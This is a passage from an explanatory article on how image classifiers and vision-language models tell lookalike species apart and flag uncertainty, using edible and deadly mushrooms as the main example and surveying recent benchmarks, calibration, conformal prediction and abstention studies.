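where *s*⁺ is the picture's similarity to the matching example, each *s*⁻ is its similarity to a negative, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Take τ = 0.07 and a similarity of 0.80 to the matching example. If the only negative is an unrelated object with a similarity of 0.20, the loss is about 0.0002 and the network learns practically nothing from the comparison. If the negative is a lookalike with a similarity of 0.75, the loss is 0.40.

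*RECOUNT* (D'Alessandro, Mahdavi-Amiri and Hamarneh, 2026) uses a loss of this kind to count one sort of object among its lookalikes, such as poblano peppers among jalapeños. An existing counting model marks every object. A filter then compares each marked object with example pictures of the target and its lookalikes, and accepts the object if the closest example shows the target. On LOOKALIKES, a collection of images covering 37 fine-grained subcategories, the average counting error fell from 30.2 objects to 8.4. The best earlier text-based system had an error of 13.3 but needed additional adaptation for each new category, and the best without such adaptation had an error of 18.5.

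Another experiment gave the filter the true position of every object, so only its ability to recognize the target mattered. The features came from DINOv3, a network pretrained on unlabeled images.

| What describes the target | Targets accepted | Lookalikes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Its name | 54% | 8.6% |
| One photograph | 62% | 8.3% |
| 12 generated pictures | 85% | 11.6% |
| 12 generated pictures, plus training on hard negatives | 87% | 9.6% |

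Most of the improvement came from more pictures of the target, and training on hard negatives added a little. The filter still accepted almost one lookalike in ten, which would be far too many if the lookalikes were death caps. A stricter threshold would accept fewer lookalikes but would also reject more genuine targets.

An image generator made the 12 pictures from a single photograph. This is reasonable for peppers, but riskier for a pair that differs in one small feature, because the generator may draw that feature incorrectly or leave it out. D'Alessandro and colleagues found that a generator given only the words "poblano peppers" drew generic green ones, so they supply a photograph. A photograph of a death cap taken from above would not show what the volva looks like.

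### What large pretrained models changed

Until about 2020, fine-grained recognition usually meant training a specialized network on thousands of labelled pictures from one field. Large pretrained models now supply features that work in many fields. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures makes the embedding of a picture similar to that of its caption. CLIP can therefore identify a mushroom without any labelled mushroom photographs, by checking whether the picture's embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a death cap" or "a photo of a coccora".

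Vision-language models, the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures, connect an image encoder to a language model so that users can ask about a picture in ordinary words. They have much broader knowledge than a specialized classifier, but they are not always better at recognition. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two on five datasets. Even after fine-tuning on the relevant pictures, the vision-language models named 66% of aircraft types correctly, against 95% for the best specialized system. The gap was only about 3 points for dishes of food.

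Larger models and more training data have not solved the problem either. Yu and colleagues found that the largest version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was less than one point more accurate on average than a much smaller one. An encoder trained on more than two billion pictures from the web did no better than DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully chosen ones.

### Pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically

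If an encoder gives two different pictures nearly the same embedding, a language model that receives only the embedding has little chance of telling them apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for such pairs by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. It collected pairs whose CLIP embeddings had a similarity above 0.95 (identical embeddings score 1) but whose DINOv2 embeddings had a similarity below 0.6. These "CLIP-blind pairs" differ in ways people easily see, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

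The test had 150 pairs of pictures, with one simple question about each picture. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures always gets one of them wrong, so it can score worse than chance.

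People can easily see the difference between the images in a CLIP-blind pair, so these pairs are not lookalikes in the usual sense. They are a clear case of a feature that is present in the image but that the encoder does not use, like the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues studied. The captions may be the reason. An encoder can match a photograph to "a dog on a lawn" without recording which way the dog is facing. Captions of mushroom photographs may likewise name the species but rarely describe the base of the stem.

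*Eyes Wide Shut?* sorted the failures into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger versions of CLIP trained on more data improved on only two, colour and the state of an object. Mixing in DINOv2 features helped vision-language models see details, but simply adding more of these features made the models worse at following instructions.

Encoders have improved since then. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that its retrained versions of CLIP match significantly more of these pictures to the right captions than the originals. Researchers still use the pairs to test new vision-language models, as in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026). It is unclear how the latest commercial models would score on the original 150 pairs.

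The nearest evidence on newer models comes from other questions that people find easy. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students to submit problems that leading chatbots had failed in October 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 67% of the questions that included a picture, and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. No model exceeded 60% on the questions that required fine visual perception, such as counting objects. The students chose questions that were difficult for chatbots, so these scores do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced both. Santelmo and colleagues also found large improvements between successive generations, so the results from 2024 are a poor guide to how well current models perform on images.

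### Where vision-language models lose the difference

A vision-language model can fail to tell two things apart because its encoder never recorded the difference or because its language model does not use what the encoder recorded. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) separated these possibilities by comparing models with their own encoders. They tested 15 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on flowers, pets, food and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each question offered the right answer and the four wrong answers that another version of CLIP scored as most similar to the picture.

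The models usually did worse than the encoders inside them. Molmo scored 68.4%, while its encoder alone scored 86.7%. The best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 4.6 points below its encoder. General ability also predicted fine-grained recognition poorly. Two models that both averaged about 48% on general tests scored 77.3% and 58.1% on the fine-grained ones.

To find the causes, Ghosh and colleagues trained variants of one model, changing one component at a time. A better language model raised fine-grained and general scores by similar amounts, about 7.5 points. A better encoder raised the fine-grained score by 4.5 points and the general score by only 1.2, provided the model was first trained on captioned pictures. Training the language model during that stage, instead of keeping it frozen, added 5.5 points to the fine-grained score. So the encoder matters, but the language model must also learn to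 connect the encoder's features with species names.

Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a much larger test of 1.01 million questions about 280,000 pictures from 13 datasets. On multiple-choice questions about birds, the model InternVL3 became less accurate as the categories narrowed. It was right 99.8% of the time when recognizing an animal as a bird, 90.8% when choosing between genera, and 61.2% when choosing between species of one genus. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions about species was 62.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. A test that mixes mushrooms from many genera could therefore make a model look much more reliable than it is at telling a coccora from a death cap.

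Yu and colleagues then compared the models' answers with linear probes of the features inside them. On satellite images of aircraft, a probe of LLaVA's features identified 94.8% correctly, but LLaVA itself answered only 60.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On pictures of skin conditions, the figures were 81.3% and 41.8%. The features distinguished the categories, but the model could not connect them with the right words. They attribute this to a shortage of specialist terms in the training data.

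On ordinary photographs of aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL answered 94.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but a probe of its features reached only 62.1%. Yu and colleagues infer that its visual features are too weak for this task. That conclusion is less convincing than the skin and satellite results, because the probe has to choose among all 100 types of aircraft while each question offers only some of them. On the skin and satellite images, the model did worse than the probe even though the questions gave it the possible answers.

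Connecting an encoder to a language model can make similar categories harder to tell apart. In LLaVA, the step that converts visual features into a form the language model can use lowered the probe's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over five datasets, and by 6.6 points on birds. Training on pictures paired with vague descriptions seems to be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by retraining this step with the exact category names.

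A misleading remark from the user can also lead a model to the wrong answer about a picture. Yu and colleagues added such remarks to questions about birds, for example that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71% to 29% on true-or-false questions, well below chance, but only from 74% to 63% on multiple-choice questions. This is a serious weakness for identifying mushrooms, because a forager may well begin by telling the chatbot which edible species the mushroom looks like.

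### Shortlisting and then comparing

People who identify mushrooms often narrow the choice to a few species and then check the features that distinguish them. Some recent systems work similarly. *SARE* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs no additional training of its networks and only three labelled pictures per class.

SARE begins by using CLIP to compare a picture with a stored average of the three examples for each class and with a written description of the class. This quickly produces a shortlist of ten. To decide whether the top candidate is reliable enough to accept, SARE calculates a score,

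*G* = *p* − η√(log *N* / 2*n*) − α*H*.

Here *p* is the confidence in the top candidate. The next term penalizes the candidate more heavily if its class came up rarely in trial runs on the labelled pictures, where *n* is the number of times the class came up and *N* is the number of successful matches. *H* is the entropy, which is high when the confidence is spread evenly over the shortlist. The constants η and α set the weights of the two penalties.

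If *G* is above a threshold, SARE accepts the top candidate. Otherwise it passes the picture and the shortlist to a vision-language model, along with up to eight written rules. SARE creates these rules by reviewing its earlier errors on the labelled pictures and writing down the features it missed. For two breeds of sled dog, a rule might be to compare the forehead markings and the tail.

Yang and colleagues measured the contribution of each component on dog breeds and bird species.

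| Components in use | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist only | 58.2% | 73.0% |
| Comparison of every picture | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Shortlist, then comparison of doubtful pictures | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Comparison of every picture, with rules | 81.3% | 88.2% |
| Shortlist, then comparison of doubtful pictures, with rules | 84.3% | 90.8% |

The rules helped in every combination, by 2.7 to 9.8 points. They changed neither the pictures nor the networks, so the additional correct answers must have depended on details that were already visible. Once the rules were available, comparing only the doubtful pictures also worked better than comparing all of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning about an easy picture can make the model change a correct answer to a wrong one.

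For deadly lookalikes, this design has two weaknesses. First, the comparison cannot choose the death cap if it is missing from the shortlist. Second, the score *G* measures doubt without accounting for harm. If the first stage gives a coccora 97% and a death cap 3%, confidence is high and entropy is low, so the system may well accept "coccora" without a closer look, although a 3% chance of a death cap is far too high. A safer version would start the comparison whenever a deadly species is on the shortlist.

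### Lookalike weeds

Shen and colleagues trained WeedNet, a large specialized model, on about 14 million photographs from iNaturalist, after pretraining it on billions of pictures from Instagram. It identified 91.0% of test photographs correctly and made no errors on 41% of the species. It got the genus right in 95.8% of the photographs, so a little over half of its errors were confusions between species of the same genus.

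To test the model on harder cases, the researchers collected pictures of 24 species that experts had previously described as lookalikes: five grasses, eight amaranths and 11 members of the carrot family. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.6%. This drop of about 30 points overstates the effect of the resemblance, because the new pictures came from university and government websites instead of iNaturalist. On other pictures from such websites, of 84 common Iowa weeds, the model scored 79.2%. The lookalike score is about 19 points below that, though this comparison also involves different species.

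WeedNet's results also varied between plant families, and it did best on the carrot family. This family is the closest parallel to edible and deadly mushrooms because it includes both caraway, which people eat, and wild parsnip, whose sap burns skin exposed to sunlight. When the model identified a plant as one of these species, it was right 97.4% of the time on average, compared with 57 to 59% for the grasses and amaranths. That figure is encouraging, but it does not measure how often the model failed to recognize wild parsnip, which is the more dangerous error.

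More training photographs made little difference overall. Across all 1,593 species, an extra 1,000 pictures was associated with an increase in accuracy of only 0.22 points. For 11 Iowa species with poor results, adding about 3,000 expert-checked pictures raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant. But the number of pictures did matter for some lookalikes. In the 16 species with accuracy below 20%, most errors went to another species of the same genus, often one with many more training pictures. The same imbalance could lead a classifier to label a rare deadly mushroom as its common edible relative.

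When a classifier misidentifies a seedling, it is hard to tell whether the photograph lacks the necessary features or the model fails to use them. A young weed has only a few leaves and none of the flowers or seed heads that botanists rely on. On a separate dataset of plants photographed as they grew, WeedNet identified only 34% of the youngest plants, but 89% after fine-tuning on that dataset. Most of the failures before fine-tuning were therefore avoidable, although the fine-tuned model may also have learned to use quirks of the new photographs, such as their backgrounds.

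### What no method can add

Crops, pooled features and embeddings are calculated from the picture, so they cannot add information that the picture lacks. A photograph taken from above, with the base of the stem buried in leaves, does not show the volva at any resolution. A language model may be able to state that the volva matters, and an image generator can draw one, but it would base the drawing on other mushrooms.

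Whether a model can tell similar species apart can depend on which part of the plant is photographed. Shen and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Michael Rzanny and others trained separate models on different parts of grasses. The flower head and the ligule, a small flap where the leaf meets the stem, were the most informative parts. When the pictures showed suitable parts, the models could identify even species that botanists find very difficult with high accuracy. A different photograph is the remedy for such grasses, though telling other pairs apart may require the location, a spore print or a DNA test.

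## Detecting that a case could be either

When a photograph isn't enough to tell an edible species from a deadly one, a system can still prevent harm by detecting that both are plausible. Suppose a classifier gives a mushroom probabilities of 30%, 20% and 15% for three edible species, and 25% and 10% for two deadly ones. An app that displays only the most likely species would name an edible one, even though the probability that the mushroom is deadly is 25% + 10% = 35%. Whether a system flags this mushroom depends on what it computes from the five probabilities.

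### Top probability, margin and entropy

Let *p*ₖ be the probability of species *k*. The simplest signal is the top probability, max *p*ₖ, where a low value indicates doubt. The margin is the top probability minus the second highest, so a small margin indicates a close contest. Entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ,

is zero when one species has all the probability and highest when every species is equally probable. For five species the maximum is 2.32 bits.

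| Mushroom | Top probability | Margin | Entropy | Probability of a deadly species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible 30%, 20%, 15%; deadly 25%, 10% | 30% | 5 points | 2.23 bits | 35% |
| The same five probabilities, all species edible | 30% | 5 points | 2.23 bits | 0% |
| Edible 96%; deadly 4% | 96% | 92 points | 0.24 bits | 4% |

All three signals correctly flag the mushroom in the top row. They also flag the one in the middle row, which is safe to eat whichever species it is, and they don't flag the one in the bottom row, although a 4% chance that it is a deadly species is far too high to eat it. Like SARE's score *G*, these signals measure uncertainty about the species rather than whether the mushroom might be deadly.

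The margin between the top two species can be wide even when the mushroom is probably deadly. If one edible species has 40% and six deadly ones have 10% each, the margin is 30 points, but the mushroom has a 60% chance of being deadly. Entropy can also mislead, because it depends heavily on how many species share the probability. An even split between a coccora and a death cap has an entropy of 1 bit, while an even split among 16 edible species has 4 bits. A system that flags everything above 1.5 bits would therefore flag the edible mushroom and pass the one that could be a death cap.

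### Adding up the deadly species

The remedy is to add the probabilities within each danger class:

*P*(deadly | *x*) = Σ *p*ₖ(*x*), summed over the deadly species *k*.

The sum is 35%, 0% and 4% for the three mushrooms in the table. The system flags a mushroom when the sum exceeds a threshold, which should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Looking only at the most probable deadly species would give 25% for the first mushroom and understate the risk.

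The summed probability of the deadly species is only as accurate as the small probabilities in it. Suppose a classifier covers 1,000 species, 50 of them deadly, and gives every species at least 0.02%. The deadly species then add up to at least 1% for every mushroom, even an obvious chanterelle. An overconfident classifier errs in the opposite direction and might assign 0.001% to death cap when the true chance is 3%.

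A species missing from the list adds nothing to the sum. For a classifier trained only on Mexican mushrooms, the sum for a death cap stays near zero if the most similar species in its training data are edible.

### Good calibration on average

Developers usually check probabilities with the expected calibration error. They sort test cases into groups by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

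ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of cases in group *b* and *n* is the total. A perfect score is zero, but a classifier can achieve it and still be badly overconfident about lookalikes.

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 mushrooms "edible", each with 99% confidence, and 9,900 of them are edible. Its calibration error is zero. Of these mushrooms, 9,700 belong to edible species with no deadly lookalike. The other 300 look like coccoras, but 100 of them are death caps. The classifier's 99% confidence implies a 1% error rate, but it is wrong about a third of the 300. Its confidence is slightly too low for the other 9,700, and the two errors cancel out in the overall average.

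Adjusting the network's confidence scores can't fix this. The common method, temperature scaling, uses a single number to make all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme. Here the 300 dangerous cases have the same confidence score as the 9,700 safe ones, so any adjustment based on confidence alone treats them identically.

Developers can detect the overconfidence by measuring calibration separately on mushrooms that resemble a deadly species. They should choose these mushrooms by species or appearance, not by the classifier's own confidence, and they need to know each specimen's true identity. They also need many specimens, because even if none of 300 chosen at random from this group is deadly, the true rate of deadly specimens could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

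### Labels of the nearest training photographs

A system can also look up the training photographs most similar to the new one and count how many show a deadly species. With *k* neighbours, the signal is

*r*(*x*) = (number of the *k* nearest photographs labelled deadly) / *k*.

Similarity here is usually measured by the distance between the pictures' embeddings. Comparing a picture with its nearest neighbours can expose an overconfident classifier. If the classifier gives "edible" 99% but six of the 20 nearest photographs show death caps, the picture needs another look. A person can also inspect the neighbours more easily than a bare probability.

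Checking only a few neighbours can miss a small risk. If 3% of the photographs in a neighbourhood show deadly mushrooms, a sample of 20 will include no deadly ones 54% of the time. A sample of 100 will miss them only 5% of the time, but a rare species may not have enough photographs for all 100 to be close.

The count also depends on how people assembled the collection. If it contains equal numbers of edible and deadly specimens, half the neighbours of a cap at 0.50 in the colour example will be deadly, although the chance that such a cap is deadly is 1% in a wood where 1 in 100 is. If the embeddings do not record the volva, the nearest photographs will be similar in other features but not necessarily in the one needed to tell deadly specimens from edible ones.

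### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of species, built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency. The developers first set aside *n* labelled photographs that the classifier has not seen in training. For each one they compute a score, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave the true species. A high score means that the classifier found the truth improbable. To cover the truth at least 90% of the time, they take the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1) in increasing order, rounding up. Call it *q*. The set for a new picture *x* is then

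*C*(*x*) = {all species *k* for which 1 − *p*ₖ(*x*) ≤ *q*}.

With 999 photographs, *q* is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.88, the set includes every species with a probability of at least 12%. For the mushroom at the start of the section, the set contains all three edible species and the deadly species with a probability of 25%, but not the deadly species with a probability of 10%. A set that contains both a harmless and a deadly class shows that the picture lies in the confusable region, and the system can flag it.

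The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as the new photographs come from the same source as the ones set aside. But it holds only on average over all cases. If 1 mushroom in 100 is deadly, the sets could leave out the true species of every deadly mushroom and still reach 90% coverage if they included it for 91% of the edible ones.

To prevent this, developers can compute a separate *q*ₖ for each class from the photographs of that class alone. The coverage then holds within each class, and developers can set it higher for the deadly ones. It also still holds if death caps become more common, provided that they look the same as before. This method needs more data, because guaranteeing 99% coverage for a species takes at least 99 photographs of it. With fewer, developers can guarantee that coverage only by including the species in every set, whatever the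 picture shows.

Guaranteed coverage does not make the classes easier to separate. In the colour example, covering 99% of each class means including "deadly" for every score above 0.32 and "edible" for every score below 0.68. About 90% of all specimens then receive both labels. Lowering the coverage to 90% reduces this share to 51%, but the sets then omit "deadly" for one deadly mushroom in ten.

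Users can easily misread a set that contains only "edible". With 99% coverage of each class, the system gives this set to 9.2% of edible caps and 1% of deadly ones. The guarantee limits how often the system leaves out "deadly" when a mushroom is deadly. That is different from the chance that a mushroom is deadly when the system has left "deadly" out, which also depends on how common deadly mushrooms are. If the two kinds are equally common, almost one in ten of the caps labelled only "edible" is deadly. If only 1 in 100 caps is deadly, that share falls to about 0.1%.

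### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities. To measure how much the networks disagree, researchers often use the mutual information,

*I* = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each network's prediction).

Suppose two networks each give a mushroom a 50% chance of being deadly. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's prediction, so *I* is zero. Now suppose one network puts the chance at 99% and the other at 1%. The average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so *I* is 0.92 bits.

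Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote a comparison with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. Similarly, networks trained on many photographs of a lookalike pair may all assign substantial probability to both species. A system that checks only for disagreement between the networks will miss such a case. Checking the entropy of their average prediction, or their average probability of "deadly", would catch it.

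Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. If they have all learned to rely on the background, they may each give a death cap in a basket a 99% chance of being edible, so entropy and disagreement would both be low.

### Overlap and unfamiliarity

Many safety methods check for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. One approach estimates how densely training examples cluster around an input and flags the input if the density is low. This approach can miss lookalikes, which often lie where the density is high.

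The colour example is an extreme case because the most ambiguous cap is also the most typical one. With equal numbers of edible and deadly specimens, the combined density of the two bell curves is highest at 0.50, where the two classes are equally probable. A detector of unusual scores would therefore flag a cap at 0.50 last. It would flag a cap at 0.90 much sooner, although that cap has a 98% chance of being deadly and is hardly ambiguous.

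A system therefore needs one signal for overlap and another for unfamiliarity. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, obtain both from a single network. After ordinary training, they run the training pictures through the network once more and collect the features from its last convolutional layer. They fit a bell-shaped cloud to the features of each class, using the class's mean and covariance. For a new picture with features *z*, the density is

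*q*(*z*) = Σ *q*(*z* | *y*) *q*(*y*), summed over the classes *y*.

A low density means the picture is unfamiliar and the network's class probabilities are unreliable. If the density is high, the system uses the entropy of those probabilities to classify the picture as ambiguous (high entropy) or clear (low entropy).

The method keeps the network's own probabilities because the clouds are a poor substitute for them. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the cloud settings that best fit the overall density generally don't give the best-calibrated class probabilities.

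Density can also fail because of feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar picture nearly the same features as a familiar one. To reduce this, Mukhoti and colleagues constrain the network so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs:

*K*_L · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≤ *d*(*z*₁, *z*₂) ≤ *K*_U · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂).

The lower limit keeps the features of different pictures apart. The upper limit stops the features from changing too much when a picture changes slightly, but it also forces two almost identical pictures to have almost identical features, even if only one shows a death cap.

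They tested the separation on Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible readings to the ordinary handwritten ones, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but could take any value for clothing. Density separated the clothing from the digits, though not clear digits from ambiguous ones. When the network trained on more digits, the density around them rose while the entropy stayed about the same, as expected if more data removes unfamiliarity but not overlap.

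Developers who confuse the two can choose the wrong pictures to label next. One experiment used a pool of 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 clear ones. When digits were chosen by density, the network was 70% accurate after 240 labels. Choosing by entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits, and accuracy peaked at 50%. A team that pays experts to label the mushroom photographs with the highest entropy might similarly spend its budget on pictures that stay ambiguous however they are labelled.

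The method detects unfamiliar things much better when they look very different from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random familiar one. For a network trained on the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 97.9% for photographs of house numbers and 91.3% for CIFAR-100, whose pictures look more like those in CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the training classes that ordinary networks tend to classify with confidence, a ResNet-50 scored only 59.4%, while guessing would score 50%.

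| Case | Entropy of one network | Disagreement in an ensemble | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | Low | Low | High |
| Known edible and deadly species that overlap | High | Low | High |
| Unlike anything in training | Low or high | High | Low |
| Unseen deadly species that resembles a known edible one | Probably low | Probably low | Probably high |

The last row is the most dangerous because every signal can resemble that of a clear and familiar mushroom. This row includes a death cap shown to a model trained only on Mexican mushrooms. Only knowledge from outside the photographs would help, such as a list of deadly species known to resemble each edible one.

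### Criticism of the two kinds of uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues treat entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use these two terms for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the entropy a model's predictions would still have after unlimited training data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, or the average entropy of the networks in an ensemble. These quantities sometimes coincide but are generally distinct.

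The mutual information has the same problem. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that it is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and can be highly inaccurate, though researchers often take it as the amount itself. Suppose five networks have trained on 20 photographs of each species and all give a mushroom a 50% chance of being deadly. The mutual information is zero because the networks agree, so by this measure more data would not help. But 10,000 more photographs might teach the networks that the shape of the stem base separates the two species.

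Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision instead. Let ℓ(*a*, *z*) be the loss from taking action *a* when the truth is *z*. The uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

*h* = min over *a* of E[ℓ(*a*, *z*)].

The measure of uncertainty depends on the decision. For the mushroom at the start of the section, suppose the task is to name the species and every wrong name has a loss of 1. The best action is to name the most probable species, and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true species, the uncertainty is the entropy.

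A forager must either eat or discard a mushroom. If the loss is 1 for discarding an edible mushroom and 1,000 for eating a deadly one, the expected loss is 350 for eating and 0.65 for discarding. The uncertainty is the smaller of these, 0.65. If all five species were edible, it would be zero, although the uncertainty about the name would still be 0.70. This explains why top probability and entropy performed so badly in the table of three mushrooms. They are reasonable measures for a botanist who wants the name, but the forager's decision depends only on the total probability of the deadly species.

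On this view, reducible uncertainty is how much *h* is expected to fall once the system has seen particular new data, so it depends on the data and on how the model learns from them. These expectations all use the model's own probabilities. An overconfident model will therefore compute a small *h* for a death cap, so developers still need to test models against verified specimens.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) agrees that the old terms have too many meanings but includes the comparison with the truth in its measure. It divides risk into a bias term, a variance term and a generalized entropy. An ensemble whose networks all give the same wrong answer would have little variance but a large bias, which developers can only measure if they know the right answer.

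Despite this criticism, the distinction between overlap and unfamiliarity still helps a developer decide whether to collect more photographs or different features. It hardly matters to the forager, since, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide now.

### Birds that the photograph does not identify

*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models can detect when a photograph is not enough to identify the species. Some birds look so similar that birdwatchers rely on their calls to tell them apart. In other photographs, the bird faces the wrong way, a branch hides part of it, or the picture is too poor. A system should either name the species or abstain and give the correct reason.

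The researchers started with 1.4 million iNaturalist observations and kept the first picture of each. Automatic filters removed pictures that had no bird or were of inadequate quality, which left 410,000. The researchers then required at least two contributors and at least one identification to genus, and removed pictures of dead birds, eggs and feathers.

To find unanswerable pictures, the researchers searched the volunteers' comments for explanations of why nobody could name the species. They kept observations that the community had identified no further than the genus and for which the search found a valid reason, which gave 5,300 pictures. An expert checked a subset using a field guide and discarded doubtful cases, which helped the researchers refine the search. The final set has 3,253 unanswerable pictures.

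For comparison, the researchers listed every species in the same genera and collected up to 200 photographs of each. They used only "Research Grade" observations, for which at least two-thirds of the volunteers agree on the identification. This produced 31,885 answerable photographs of 3,442 species.

Both sets are imperfect. An iNaturalist observation may include a location and several pictures, so the volunteers may have agreed on a species using evidence that the chosen picture does not show. Some "answerable" photographs could therefore be unanswerable on their own. Conversely, Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that a later picture in an unanswerable observation may be clearer. The unanswerable set is also uneven, with 85% of its pictures coming from 61 genera.

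#### What the researchers measured

The main measure of abstention uses the model's top probability. The model abstains when this probability falls below a threshold, which the researchers vary across its full range. At each setting, they record the share of unanswerable pictures and the share of answerable pictures on which the model abstains. The area under the resulting curve, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the chance that a random unanswerable picture has a lower top probability than a random answerable one. A perfect model scores 100, and random guessing scores 50.

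A model could look cautious by abstaining on everything, so a second measure rewards answers that are both correct and specific. It adds the probabilities of the species in a genus to get the probability of the genus, just as one can add the probabilities of deadly mushrooms. A model that is unsure which of the 53 species of crows and ravens a picture shows can then still answer "crow or raven". A third measure tracks how accuracy changes as the model abstains on more of the pictures it is least confident about.

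The researchers tested ten image encoders: several versions of CLIP, MetaCLIP and WildCLIP, plus SigLIP and BioCLIP, which specializes in living things. They also tested six vision-language models: InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

#### Confidence barely separated the two sets

Even for the answerable birds, BioCLIP named the right species only 17.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7% and GPT-5 10.4%. All three did far better than chance, since there were 3,442 species to choose from.

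The models did worse at separating answerable from unanswerable pictures. Scores ranged from 39.2 to 53.2, and 15 of the 16 models scored below 50, which means those 15 tended to be slightly more confident about pictures nobody could identify. Using entropy or the margin instead of the top probability made little difference, although the margin did best.

This may be partly because the unanswerable birds were easier to place in a genus. GPT-5 named the right genus for 58.6% of them, compared with 45.6% of the answerable birds. Crows and large gulls are common in the unanswerable set. A model can be confident that a bird is a crow but have little basis for choosing the species, and it may still give one species a fairly high probability.

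Models that were better at identifying species were not consistently better at abstaining. SigLIP had the best separation score, 53.2, but named only 3.7% of species correctly. In the MetaCLIP family, the largest model scored 66.0 for correct and specific answers, compared with 54.2 for the smallest, but its separation score was lower, at 42.5 compared with 47.2. Lawrence and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and abstention among the encoders. They report a coefficient of 0.60, but the scores they publish for the ten encoders give about −0.2. Ten models are too few to rule out a link, but these results give developers little basis for inferring one ability from the other.

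#### Range maps

Location can help identify a species, but a photograph may not show it. The researchers used a model of where species live to remove candidate species unlikely to occur where the picture was taken. The average score for correct and specific answers rose from 57.2 to 88.1, largely because the remaining candidates almost always belonged to the right genus.

Average separation rose only from 45.8 to 47.7, improving for the encoders but falling for the vision-language models. A range map can exclude a lookalike that lives on another continent, but not one that lives in the same wood. It may even make a model more confident by shortening the list of candidates. Using range maps for mushrooms would carry an extra risk, because death caps can appear where a map does not show them, as they did in California.

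#### Wrong reasons and fragile instructions

The researchers also let vision-language models answer in their own words and recorded when they declined to name a species. The models abstained about as often whatever the problem was. The most cautious of the four models whose rates they compared abstained on 28% of the poor pictures, 29% of those with a bad angle or an obstruction, and 28% of those where identifying the bird required its call.

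When models abstained, the reason they gave was usually poor picture quality. Qwen2.5-VL gave the correct reason for every abstention when quality was the problem, but for only 57.6% when the problem was the angle or an obstruction. The models almost never gave the lack of an animal's call as the reason. A wrong reason can do harm, because a user told that the picture is blurred will take a sharper one, which still contains no sound. A similar mistake with a mushroom would be to ask for better light when the missing feature is the spore colour.

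Small changes in wording also affected how often the models abstained. Lawrence and colleagues wrote 15 equivalent versions of each instruction. With a plain request for the species, InternVL3's abstention rate on unanswerable pictures had a standard deviation of 10 points across these versions, which they describe as a reasonable range of 3% to 23%. Gemma 3 never abstained on the plain request. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average rate from 15% to 67% but increased the variation between wordings. These rates cover only the unanswerable pictures, so they do not show how often the more cautious instruction would have made the model abstain on answerable ones.

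The results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Newer versions have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also ran both with minimal reasoning, so the models had little opportunity to compare species before answering. BioCLIP 2, a newer encoder, named 41% of species correctly, but 56.5% of the answerable photographs also appear in its training data. The finding that a test of identification does not measure abstention is the most likely to last, because it depends on what the two tests contain rather than on the age of the models.

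### Guessing on text questions

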